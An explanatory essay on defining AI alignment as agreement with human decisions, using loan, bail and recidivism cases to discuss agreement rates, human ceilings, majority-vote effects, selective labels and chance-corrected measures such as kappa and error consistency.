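# Alignment as Agreement with Human Decisions: What It Means for a Model to Match Human Judgement

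## Alignment as agreement with human decisions

An AI system is aligned, in the most general sense, when it acts as people want it to. Researchers differ over how to check that. One way is to give a model cases that people decide for a living and see whether it makes the same decisions.

Suppose an applicant wants a $15,000 loan to buy a van for a delivery business. Her income covers the repayments with a little to spare, but two years ago she missed three credit card payments during what a note in the file describes as a long illness. A loan officer reads the file, hesitates over the missed payments, and approves the loan. A language model, a program that works by predicting how a text continues, receives the same file with a request for a yes or a no and answers "no".

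If alignment means agreement with human decisions, the model is misaligned on this file because its decision differs from the officer's. This is true even if the applicant later defaults and one might say that the model was right and the officer wrong. It is also true if the bank has a rule against lending after three missed payments, in which case the officer bent the rule and the model did not.

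Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, gave language models real mortgage applications and compared the models' recommendations with the lenders' decisions. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) examined whether an older kind of machine learning could reach the same decisions as a bank's loan managers, who may change a computed risk score after reading the file, often because of "soft" information.

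A *consequential judgement* is a decision about a person or a dispute that can do someone real harm, such as a decision about a loan, bail, hiring, medical treatment or a court case. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* similarly defines a "consequential decision" as one that bears on a person's access to education, work, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. It excludes routine matters such as scheduling. Its list does not name bail or court rulings, so consequential judgement is the wider term. The statute takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as California's rules on automated decisions (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). It also lets people ask for a human to reconsider an unfavourable decision where that is commercially reasonable, a right that is useful only if the human might decide differently from the machine.

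Let x be a case, meaning everything in the file. Let h(x) be the human decision and m(x) the model's decision, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Let y be the later outcome, with 1 for repayment and 0 for default. In the example, h(x) = 1, m(x) = 0, and nobody knows y yet.

The notation h(x) simplifies human decisions in two ways. Two officers may decide the same file differently, so a case may not have a single human decision, and choosing whose decisions to count is a hard problem. Many decisions are also more than a yes or no. For example, a bank can approve a loan but charge a very high interest rate. Colorado's statute counts materially worse terms as an adverse outcome, as well as refusals, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

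### Four things to compare a model's decision with

The obvious comparison is between the model's output m(x) and the outcome y, to check whether the people the model would have approved repaid. This comparison does not use the officer's opinion.

One can also compare the model with the officer, m(x) with h(x), and leave the outcome out of it.

One can also ask whether a model decides for the same reasons as the officer. The officer forgave the missed payments because an illness explained them, but a model might approve the same applicant because of her postcode. A record of decisions alone cannot show whether the reasons match, since the same decision can be made for many reasons.

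Finally, one can hold the model to a stated principle or a law. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds that include race and sex. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) ties its lending test to that act. The test uses sets of loan files that are identical except for a name that signals race and gender. It checks whether the model's decision changes with the name, which requires no human decision.

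A model can do well on one of these comparisons and badly on another. Suppose a bank's officers have for years refused loans to applicants from a certain neighbourhood, most of whom would have repaid. A model that also refuses them scores well on agreement with the officers but badly on outcomes, and using it may be illegal. Approving them would reverse the two scores.

Alignment as agreement means the comparison of m(x) with h(x). Call the set of human decisions that serves as the standard the *human benchmark*. A model is aligned with that benchmark to the extent that m(x) = h(x) across its cases, and the simplest measure is the *agreement rate*:

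agreement rate = (number of cases where m(x) = h(x)) ÷ (number of cases)

In *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) ask language models to predict whether defendants will reoffend, and report the models' accuracy separately from their agreement with human predictions. They argue briefly that agreement is worth studying because decisions, like preferences, encode human values.

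Other researchers also measure agreement with people but define it differently. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), a model passes if it leans to the same side as most people, even if it leans much more strongly. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) is stricter and requires the spread of a model's answers over repeated queries to match the spread of human answers. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measures agreement on a fixed scenario and, separately, whether changing the scenario shifts the model's judgements as it shifts people's. All three still use human judgements as the standard, rather than an outcome or a rule.

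### Why define alignment by decisions?

In most writing on alignment, the first step is to find out or write down what people value, and the next is to train the model to respect it. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) calls this top-down when it starts from a stated ethical framework and bottom-up when it learns from human behaviour. Alignment as agreement with human decisions is a bottom-up approach.

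Values are a difficult starting point for alignment because they are hard to define. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes value alignment researchers for rarely defining values and, in practice, training models on whatever preferences people have demonstrated. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review, describes values as competing, changeable, sensitive to context and difficult to express. Decisions avoid these problems because they can be recorded, as when a bank records that an officer approved a loan on a certain date.

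A deeper argument than convenience is that a principle, however well stated, often does not determine what to do in a given case. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) makes this argument using hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation. A clear principle can still leave open which features of a case matter, how broadly to read the principle, and how much it weighs against others. Someone has to settle those questions before reaching a decision, and the principle does not specify how.

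In the loan case, for example, suppose the bank has two reasonable principles: lend only to people who are likely to repay, and do not penalise people for misfortunes outside their control. The missed payments count against the applicant under the first principle, but the officer should disregard them under the second, so knowing both principles does not help the officer decide.

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, give this a formal shape. They study annotators, the people or programs that choose the better of two chatbot responses when developers train a model, but their scheme carries over to a loan with little change. Let each principle favour approval (+1), favour refusal (−1), or favour neither (0). Then exactly one of three things holds:

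- *Consensus*: at least one principle takes a side, and no two principles take opposite sides.
- *Conflict*: at least two principles take opposite sides.
- *Indifference*: every principle gives 0.

The principles determine the decision only under consensus. Otherwise the decider has what Buyl and colleagues call discretion, a term they borrow from legal philosophy. H. L. A. Hart and Ronald Dworkin argued over how much latitude judges have when the law gives no answer or supports conflicting ones. Dworkin held that a rule either applies or doesn't, while principles have weight, so a judge must balance them against each other.

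Buyl and colleagues doubt that writing better principles will solve this problem. Adding principles reduces cases of indifference but probably creates new conflicts. Making them more specific removes some conflicts but leaves more cases that no principle covers.

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* that precise drafting does not remove the problem either. They gave GPT-4 control of an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. When a couple wanted to ride to the lobby during a lockdown against a deadly virus, GPT-4 locked them in. After being told that time had passed, it let them out under the same laws, on the grounds that holding them longer would do more harm than good.

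Courts face the same difficulty, and He and colleagues describe how courts limit it. One way is precedent, which requires a court to follow earlier rulings and so narrows the ways it can read a statute. If lawyers learn what a vague statute requires partly from how judges have applied it, a model's developers might reasonably look to past decisions too.

Decisions also carry information that the people who make them could not write down. Ask a loan officer how many months of steady work make up for one missed payment, and you will probably not get a number. But the officer decides hundreds of files, and those decisions imply something like one. Buyl and colleagues show how to recover it for principles. Collect the cases in which two principles conflict, and count how often the decider sides with each. Suppose that prudence and leniency conflict in 100 files and that the officer sides with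 prudence in 70. The "supremacy" of prudence over leniency is then 0.7. To turn such shares into a ranking, Buyl and colleagues give each principle c a weight w_c, and choose the weights so that

share of conflicts that c wins against c′ ≈ 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w_c − w_c′))

This is how chess ratings predict the result of a game from the difference between two players' ratings. With only two principles, the fit is exact, and the difference between their weights is ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85. The officer need never have thought about these weights. But the method does require someone to judge which decision each principle favours in each case. Buyl and colleagues assume a perfect judge for this and use the language model GPT-4o in its place.

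For models in particular, another reason to study decisions is that their stated moral positions may poorly predict how they handle cases. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) cites work on this "value-action gap". To learn how a model will treat loan applicants, it is therefore better to give it loan applications than to ask about its moral position.

The argument from interpretation shows that someone must exercise judgement, but not that loan officers have exercised it well. It also gives no support to human decisions under consensus. Buyl and colleagues call a choice arbitrary when it goes against a consensus of principles, and by that standard an officer who refuses an applicant whom every principle favours has made a mistake that a model should not copy. The case for the human benchmark is not much stronger under indifference, because no principle on the list can explain the officer's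 choice. Human decisions have their best claim to be the standard where principles conflict, and it would be a mistake to extend that claim to every loan application.

### Two senses of "matching accuracy"

A claim that a model "matches human accuracy" can mean that the model is right as often as people are, or that it gives the same answers as people do. *Outcome accuracy* is how often a decision proves right against a later fact or an accepted standard, so in the first sense the share of cases with m(x) = y equals the share with h(x) = y. The second sense is a high agreement rate.

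Agreement and accuracy are easy to confuse but only loosely connected. Suppose a loan officer and a model each judge 100 loans with known outcomes, and each is right on 70. If they are wrong about the same 30 loans, they agree on all 100, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are the same answer. If all the model's mistakes fall on loans that the officer got right, they agree on only 40. Two deciders with the same accuracy a, where a is at least one half, can agree on anything from 2a − 1 of the cases to all of them. This range narrows as accuracy rises, and at 95% accuracy it runs from 90% to 100%.

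Agreement limits how far the model's accuracy can be from the officer's. Wherever the model and the officer differ, exactly one of them is right, so the gap in accuracy cannot exceed the share of cases on which they disagree. With 95% agreement, the gap is at most five percentage points. But high agreement does not guarantee high accuracy. If the officer is right 60% of the time, a model that agrees with the officer in 95% of cases is right between 55% and 65% of the time.

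A model also cannot be more accurate than people without disagreeing with them. If the officer is right on 70 loans and the model on 85, they must differ on at least 15. A developer who trains the model to agree with the officer on every loan is therefore aiming for 70 correct decisions instead of 85.

Unlike outcome accuracy, agreement between a model and human judges can be computed without y. This is a practical advantage because y is often missing, and when it is present, it may be a poor measure. When a bank refuses a loan, for example, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Mallari and colleagues use records of later arrests to stand for reoffending, and critics have questioned whether such records measure it properly.

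### Asking a language model for a decision

A bank keeps its files as rows in a table, but a language model takes text, so someone must first turn the loan application x into words. *Accept or Deny?* (2025) compares several ways of writing out an application for a model to judge.

The next step is to instruct the model. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) uses a system message, a standing instruction placed before the user's text, to tell the model to act as a loan officer and make a decision. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) wrote questions for 70 decisions, from mortgages to parole, and phrased each one so that "yes" is the good result for the person concerned.

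The researchers then have to extract the model's answer. A language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next, so Tamkin and colleagues divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If "yes" has 0.60 and "no" has 0.20, the result is 0.75. If any result above one half counts as approval, then m(x) = 1 in this case. Not every company discloses these probabilities. Mallari and colleagues instead set the temperature to zero, which minimizes randomness in the choice of words, and use a program to search the reply for a yes, a no or a refusal to answer. A refusal cannot equal h(x), so it lowers the agreement rate unless the researchers exclude refusals.

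Each of these choices can change the decision, so m(x) depends on the prompt and the way the reply is read, as well as on the model. Morla and colleagues vary the prompt so that the model either decides at once, must reason step by step first, or may ask for one more piece of information, although none arrives. The third version is closer to how people work, since a loan officer who is unsure about the missed payments can telephone the applicant. A prompt that allows only "yes" or "no" doesn't let the model ask, so the comparison may be between a model's decision based on the file alone and a human decision based on more.

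## Choosing the human decisions to compare with

Suppose the bank gives the van applicant's file to ten loan officers, and six of them approve it. The human decision h(x) could be the decision of the officer who happened to handle the file, the majority's decision, or the one the bank finally recorded. A model that answers "no" disagrees with the majority but agrees with four of the ten officers. Its agreement rate therefore depends on which decision the researchers choose as h(x) before they run the model.

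### One officer, a panel or the bank's records

Agreement with a single officer measures how well the model imitates that officer, including habits that no colleague shares. If each file instead goes to an officer picked at random from the staff, the agreement rate estimates how often the model would give an applicant the same answer as the officer they happened to get.

Many researchers collect several opinions on each case and take the majority vote. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) argues that this is usually a mistake. Suppose that for each case in a test, 60% of people would say yes, and a model always says yes. A randomly chosen person agrees with the model 60% of the time. But the majority of a three-person panel says yes 64.8% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4), and as the panel grows, the model's score against the majority approaches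 100%, even though the model hasn't changed. Resnick and colleagues advise scoring the model against each person separately and averaging the scores.

They make an exception when some fact settles the question and a mistake does the same harm whether the case was easy or hard. Researchers should then use the fact. A biopsy shows whether a patient has a tumour, so there is no need to count radiologists' votes. If such a fact exists but nobody can obtain it, Resnick and colleagues prove that no panel, however large, is sure to give the right score. A loan file raises both kinds of question. Whether the applicant will repay is a matter of fact, but no later event settles whether an illness excuses three missed payments.

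A majority vote can also hide what people disagree about. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines posts on the border between hate speech and merely offensive speech. When two annotators gave a post different labels, 73.1% of the time they had marked substantially overlapping words as their evidence. They seem to have read the post in the same way but applied different thresholds for hate speech, and a majority label records only one of those thresholds.

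The choice between experts and lay people matters too. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took classification tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text is about taxes. The three authors, all doctoral students, and 13 language models classified 100 texts per study under the same written instructions, and 165 paid online workers classified some of the texts. All but the oldest model agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with one another. The online workers agreed with the students less than the models did, which Nakamura and colleagues had expected because such workers have less reason to pay attention. A lay panel might also disagree with loan officers for a better reason, such as believing that banks are too hard on the sick, so a low agreement rate could come from either inattention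 or a different standard.

An institution's past record is inexpensive to use and contains real decisions. *A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court* (2017) describes a model, built before today's language models, that predicted 70.2% of the US Supreme Court's case outcomes over nearly two centuries and 71.9% of the individual justices' votes. These are different benchmarks because a ruling combines the votes of several justices. Most institutions publish only the final decision. A bank's records, for example, would not show that four of ten officers had wanted to refuse a loan.

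A record of decisions also reflects whatever influenced them, including judges' departures from the law and the advice of earlier algorithms. If an algorithm influenced the decisions, a model that agrees with the record agrees partly with that algorithm. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommendations of leniency raised the number of lenient decisions in marginal cases by 50%, perhaps because judges who follow a recommendation get less of the blame if the defendant commits a violent crime.

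### The human ceiling

When people disagree with one another, no model can agree with all of them. Let p be the share of people who would say yes to a case. A model that says yes agrees with a randomly chosen person with probability p, and a model that says no does so with probability 1 − p. The best it can do is the larger of the two. Two randomly chosen people both say yes with probability p² and both say no with probability (1 − p)², so they agree with each other with probability

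p² + (1 − p)²

Suppose that half of a bank's files split its officers 95 to 5 and the other half split them 60 to 40.

| Files | Best possible model and one officer | Two officers |
|---|---|---|
| Split 95 to 5 | 95% | 90.5% |
| Split 60 to 40 | 60% | 52% |
| All files | 77.5% | 71.3% |

The *human ceiling* is the highest agreement a model can reach with individual people. At this bank it is 77.5%, even for a model that predicts exactly how the officers would split on every file. An agreement rate of 77% would therefore be close to the maximum here, but poor at a bank whose officers always agreed.

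The best possible model always gives the officers' more common answer. It agrees with them more often than they agree with one another, because each officer is sometimes in the minority. If there are two possible answers and each officer gives the more common one with probability p, the model's advantage is (1 − p)(2p − 1), which is largest at p = 0.75, where it is 12.5 percentage points. A model that "agrees with people more than people agree with each other" may therefore have learned only what most people say.

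Resnick and colleagues suggest expressing a model's score as a number of people. A model's "rater equivalence" is the size of the smallest human panel that predicts another person's judgement better than the model does. At the bank in the example, one officer predicts another's decision 71.3% of the time, and the majority of three officers predicts it 73.7% of the time. A model that scored 73% would fall between one officer and a panel of three.

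Published comparisons often set a model's agreement with the majority beside the agreement between two people, but these figures have different maximums. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people and a language model judged which of two arguments was more persuasive. The model matched the human majority 72.0% of the time, while two people agreed only 56.0% of the time. A model could match the majority every time, but it could agree with a single person at most 65.2% of the time on average, because that was the average share of people who sided with the majority. If the model's matches were spread evenly over the arguments, it would agree with a single person about 0.72 × 0.652 + 0.28 × 0.348 of the time, or 57%, which is barely more often than two people agreed with each other. The true figure is probably a little higher, since the model matched the majority more often where people agreed more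 strongly.

*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) reports a similar pair of numbers for an automated judge of images. The judge agreed with the majority of four people 67.9% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 57.6% of the time. The paper also compares the judge with each person separately. After a correction for chance, the judge's agreement with each person was within the range of agreement between the people themselves. This is better evidence that the judge could take the place of a fifth person than its agreement with the majority.

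In practice nobody knows p, and researchers estimate it from a few people, which makes the ceiling look too high. Suppose people overall are divided 50 to 50 on a case. Any three of them will still split at least 2 to 1, and the majority's share will average 75%, although no model could agree with individuals more than half the time. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) tries to correct for this kind of bias in ceilings for emotion-labelling tasks.

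The ceiling can also change with the instructions. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one of their tasks to give clearer definitions and guidance on mixed cases. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among the three students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed more with the students. If the bank told its officers whether illness excuses missed payments, the six-to-four split over the van might disappear. A low ceiling may therefore come from vague instructions or from a real difference in values, and it is worth checking which.

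### Judging facts and judging violations

The question people answer matters as much as who answers it. A bank might ask annotators whether an applicant has "a recent history of missed payments" and refuse everyone who gets a yes. Or it might show annotators its rule against lending to people with such a history and ask whether the applicant breaks it. Logically, the answers to the two questions should match.

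Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that asking people whether an item has prohibited features gives different results from asking them whether it breaks a rule. They invented four simple codes covering dress, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, 20 people labelled each of 2,000 images or short texts under each of two conditions. In the descriptive condition, people said whether each feature was present without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted an item as a violation if a person reported any of the three. In the normative condition, people read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their answer.

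People found fewer violations when they judged the rule directly. The average gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and under 8 points for clothing and comments. It was wider for items on which people already disagreed. Among the contentious meals, 63% received significantly different verdicts in the two conditions. The gap remained when Balagopalan and colleagues told a further group what setting the features were for, without giving them the rule. This tested whether people who saw the rule judged differently because they knew the context, since a skirt may be short for an office but not for a party.

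They then trained image and text classifiers on the two sets of labels. Classifiers trained on the descriptive labels were less accurate at predicting people's verdicts on violations, and in all four settings they wrongly reported more violations. Accuracy fell about as much as it did when 50 to 95% of the training data was discarded. A bank that trained a model on its annotators' factual answers might likewise get a model that is harsher than the annotators would have been.

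Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone. They did not test that explanation directly, and all their participants came from one website for paid online tasks. The gap is based on 40,000 labels per condition for each code, and it is enough to show that a benchmark for consequential judgement should ask people for the judgement, not only for the facts it depends on.

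### Outcomes that nobody sees

Human decisions are an awkward benchmark, but outcomes can't always replace them, because some decisions prevent the relevant outcome from being observed. A refused loan has no outcome to check, and nobody sees what a jailed defendant would have done if released. This is usually called the selective labels problem. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D’Amour (2025) describes meeting it while advising a company that made small loans. The company could check the model where it was stricter than the loan officers, because those borrowers had received loans, but not where it was more lenient.

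Five researchers introduced that name in 2017. According to D'Amour, they compared decision-makers on how many people each released or approved and how many bad outcomes followed. The same five wrote the best-known machine-learning study of bail, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017). It concluded that an algorithm could improve on judges' decisions, but this depends on estimates of what jailed defendants would have done if released.

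A randomized trial needs fewer assumptions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses one in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to demand cash bail or release the person without a deposit. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment turns age and criminal history into risk scores, and a rule turns those scores into a recommendation. The researchers computed the recommendation in all 1,891 cases but showed it to the judge in about half, chosen at random.

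The random choice avoids part of the problem by making the two groups alike, so about the same number of people in each would commit no new crime if released. Suppose this number is 75 in every 100. If the judge releases 60 of the 75 without the recommendation and 63 with it, the recommendation has prevented three unnecessary demands for bail. Researchers can count the 60 and the 63 because those people went free, and they do not need to know the 75 to calculate the difference.

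Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the judge's accuracy. But the judge agreed with the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without seeing it and in 75.5% after seeing it, based on counts that Imai (2025), a co-author, gave in a talk on the trial. Agreement rose without a detectable gain in accuracy, which is a reason to collect a human benchmark from people who have not seen the model's answer.

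Comparing the judge with the formula alone is harder, since the formula was never used alone to decide a case. In 9.4% of the cases without a visible recommendation, the judge demanded bail when following the formula would have meant release. Either the judge or the formula was wrong in each of these cases, but nobody can tell which. With this half of the trial alone, the difference between their error rates could be anywhere in a range about 19 percentage points wide. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrowed the range by combining both halves.

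Even so, Ben-Michael and colleagues could conclude that following the formula would have led to unnecessary bail more often than the judge's decisions did. They found no clear difference for the opposite mistake, releasing someone who then commits a crime. They also gave the formula's inputs to Llama 3, a language model that is now well behind the best, and it too recommended unnecessary bail more often than the judge imposed it. In both comparisons the judge may have had more information, since a judge may also read a police affidavit and hear from a defence lawyer about the person's family and job. The team had only interim data, covering about 40% of the trial's cases, and present the results as an illustration of their method.

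### Are human decisions the right target?

Despite these difficulties, some researchers would rather train and test models on outcomes. Their best argument is that people decide badly, so there is little reason to want a model to agree with them. Kleinberg and colleagues also had their algorithm predict what judges would do, and inferred from the results that judges treat "noise" as signal. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the bail judges it studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it.

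The Dane County trial is some evidence on the other side, though it involved a different court and a different algorithm. A more basic reply is that an outcome does not tell anyone what to decide. Let r be the probability that a defendant commits a crime if released. Count the cost of a release followed by a crime as 1, and let ℓ be the cost of demanding bail from someone who would have committed none. Releasing the defendant has an expected cost of r, and demanding bail has an expected cost of ℓ(1 − r). Bail is the better choice only when

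r > ℓ ÷ (1 + ℓ)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, ℓ = 1 and the threshold is 50%. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge was clearly preferable to the formula once ℓ reached 1.78, a threshold of 64%. A perfect record of outcomes would help to estimate r but not ℓ, because somebody has to decide how bad it is to demand bail from a person who would have done nothing wrong. The two mistakes also harm different people. In lending, as D'Amour points out, the lender loses money on a bad loan, while the applicant is harmed by a mistaken refusal.

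Outcomes are therefore the better standard for the prediction inside a decision, provided they exist and measure the right thing. Arrest records, for example, may not measure the right thing. Human judgement is still needed to weigh the two mistakes against each other. Past decisions are evidence of how people have weighed them, but do not prove that people weighed them correctly.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to using human choices as a target even for the weighing. It argues that AI systems should follow "normative standards appropriate to their social roles", and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. On this view, people's choices are only information about the standards. An annotator who marks one chatbot response as less harmful than another is judging how well each meets a standard of harmlessness, not reporting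 a personal wish. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adopts this reading and adds that a model trained on annotators' choices reflects only the choices made at one time, while society keeps changing. A bank's old files likewise don't reflect later changes in society.

A loan approval fits this account well, since an officer who approves the loan for the van is judging that it is a good loan for the bank to make. The account also gives the bank a reason to discount its officers' refusals of creditworthy applicants from one neighbourhood, because they are poor evidence of what good lending requires. A developer who only maximizes agreement has no reason to leave those refusals out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue that if most annotators fail to notice some form of discrimination, a model trained on their judgements will do harm. They suggest giving more weight to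 the people the harm affects most.

*Position* (2026) goes further, arguing that AI should not follow aggregated human preferences at all, because even coherent preferences often lead societies into dysfunction. The argument is less convincing for professional decisions than for preferences in general. A loan officer works under rules and may have to defend a decision to a supervisor, so the decision reflects more than the officer's own preferences.

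The main reply to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues is that standards, like principles, still need someone to apply them. They largely accept this. They would train AI assistants on human judgements of what a good assistant does, and they grant that even a formal theory of moral reasoning must ultimately be checked against human judgements. The remaining dispute is over which judgements to use. Balagopalan and colleagues prefer collecting new ones, in settings designed to limit bias, to copying historical decisions. They admit that this is much more expensive. They do not discuss another drawback, which is that people who label invented cases do not have to face an applicant or explain a loss afterwards.

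The people affected by a system may also never agree on its standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that developers could use standards that people would hypothetically agree to, and that where a system has little effect on outsiders, each party can run its own system. Separate systems would help little with bail or credit, because a lender that sets its own standards still applies them to applicants who had no say. Using hypothetical agreement requires someone to work out what lenders and applicants would accept, and past decisions that both sides regarded as fair are an obvious source of evidence.

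## Measuring how often model and human agree

Once a bank has chosen its human benchmark, it can easily count how often a model's decisions match, but the resulting agreement rate is harder to interpret. A rate of 80% could be close to the highest possible or no better than chance, depending on how accurate the model and the officers are and what share of each one's decisions are yes.

### How accuracy limits agreement

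Suppose that a model is right in a share a of yes-or-no cases, a person is right in a share b, and both are right in a share s. The model alone is then right in a − s of the cases, and the person alone in b − s. They disagree in exactly these cases, so

agreement = 1 − (a − s) − (b − s) = 1 − a − b + 2s

Agreement is highest when s is as large as it can be, which is the smaller of a and b. It is lowest when the correct answers of the two deciders overlap as little as possible. If a + b is more than 1, they must overlap somewhere, and s is at least a + b − 1. Otherwise s can be zero. Putting these values into the formula gives

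|a + b − 1| ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |a − b|

Two deciders who are each right 65% of the time can agree on from 30% to 100% of cases. If one is right 89% of the time and the other 60%, they agree on between 49% and 71% of cases.

These limits hold only for the cases in the test. *Rashomon Alignment* (Santos, van der Putten and colleagues, 2026) gives an artificial example of two models that are each right on 94% of test cases. They must agree on at least 88% of those cases, yet they agree on only 45% of all possible combinations of inputs. The 45% exaggerates the problem because many combinations never occur in practice, such as a 20-year-old loan applicant with 30 years of steady work. Still, a bank that starts lending to a new kind of customer can't assume that its old agreement rate will hold.

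### The recidivism study

Mallari and colleagues compared how well lay people, a commercial risk score and language models predicted whether the same 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, would commit another crime within two years. The outcomes came from arrest records, which showed a new arrest for 47.6% of the defendants.

The risk score came from COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The score runs from 1 to 10, and Mallari and colleagues counted 5 or more as a "yes".

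The human decisions came from an earlier experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College. They paid online workers to read short descriptions of the defendants, which gave each person's sex, age, current charge and criminal record. Twenty workers judged each defendant, and their majority vote became the human decision, here called the crowd's decision. Dressel and Farid ran the experiment twice, with 400 workers each time, and told only one group the defendants' race.

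Mallari and colleagues put the same descriptions and question to GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral NeMo, three language models from 2024. The crowd was right 67% of the time and COMPAS 65.2%, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), and the language models were on average within two percentage points of COMPAS. Although the crowd, COMPAS and the models were about equally accurate, they did not agree equally often.

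| Pair | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Language models and crowd | 83–87% |
| Language models and COMPAS | 60–67% |
| Crowd and COMPAS | 69% |

The ranges cover different models and racial groups. These figures can't be predicted from the accuracies, which are consistent with almost any agreement rate above about 30%.

Language models may agree with the workers because they judge defendants as people do, or because both read the same few facts, which leaves less room for disagreement. COMPAS, as Dartmouth notes, uses more than a hundred pieces of information. The study can't separate these explanations. It also compares the models with the majority answer of 20 workers, which a model can match more often than it could match a single worker's.

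All three models predicted reoffending more often than it occurred, whereas the crowd and COMPAS predicted it at close to the true rate. A difference in prediction rates limits agreement, just as a difference in accuracy does. If a model predicts reoffending for 60% of defendants and the crowd does so for 48%, they must disagree on at least 12% of defendants, even if they rank them by risk in the same order. Some of the 13 to 17% disagreement between the models and the crowd may therefore come from the models' tendency to predict reoffending more often, rather than from different assessments of particular people.

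Mistral NeMo had the lowest accuracy and agreed least with both the crowd and COMPAS. Mallari and colleagues wonder whether it lacks some alignment that safety training gave the other two models. Three models are weak evidence for this, especially since Mistral NeMo is also much smaller than Llama 3.2 90B.

In further runs, Mallari and colleagues added all 20 workers' votes to the prompt, the COMPAS score, or both. The prompts with votes presented the workers as expert judges. The votes raised agreement with the crowd, the score raised agreement with COMPAS, and the two together raised both, though by less. The additions also reduced the models' yes answers and improved their accuracy, which rose more with the COMPAS score than with the votes. For some groups of defendants, the models became more accurate than the crowd.

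The higher agreement in these runs does not show that the models would have reached the same decisions alone. For instance, Mistral NeMo predicted that a 61-year-old charged with driving on a suspended licence would reoffend, and listed among its reasons that 16 of the 20 "expert judges" had voted yes.

Adding a photo also changed the decisions of GPT-4o and Llama. They generally answered yes less often, even when the image was a placeholder that showed neither race nor gender. Mallari and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of an image affects the models. However, they instructed the models to act as a judge only in the runs with images, because GPT-4o otherwise refused to answer most of the time. That instruction may have caused the change.

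### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Imagine that a loan officer and a model each approve 90% of files at random, without reading them. They both approve 81% of the files and both refuse 1%, so they agree on 82%. *Kappa*, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond what chance would produce, divided by the most that could be reached beyond chance:

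kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. For yes-or-no decisions, let q be the share of cases in which the model says yes and r the share in which the person does. Chance agreement is then

qr + (1 − q)(1 − r)

Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested how well language models judge which of two chatbot answers is better. On one set of comparisons, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the reference verdicts 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was 0.51. The percentage leaves out ties, which may explain part of the gap.

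*Error consistency* is kappa computed on whether each decider was right or wrong, instead of on the answers themselves. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced it to find out whether two deciders fail on the same cases. The formula is the same, but "agreement" now means that both are right or both are wrong, and chance agreement depends on the accuracies:

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

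In a yes-or-no task, a model and a human give the same answer exactly when both are right or both are wrong. Kappa and error consistency therefore use the same observed agreement and differ only in how much they subtract for chance.

The crowd and COMPAS make a convenient example. They agreed on 692 of the 1,000 defendants, and together with their accuracies this fixes how many each got right:

| | COMPAS right | COMPAS wrong |
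|---|---|---|
| Crowd right | 507 | 163 |
| Crowd wrong | 145 | 185 |

If their mistakes had been independent, they would have been both right or both wrong in 0.670 × 0.652 + 0.330 × 0.348 of the cases, or about 55.2%. So

error consistency = (0.692 − 0.552) ÷ (1 − 0.552) ≈ 0.31

Ordinary kappa is a little higher, at about 0.38. The crowd and COMPAS each predicted that nearly half the defendants would reoffend, so their answers would have agreed about 50% of the time by chance.

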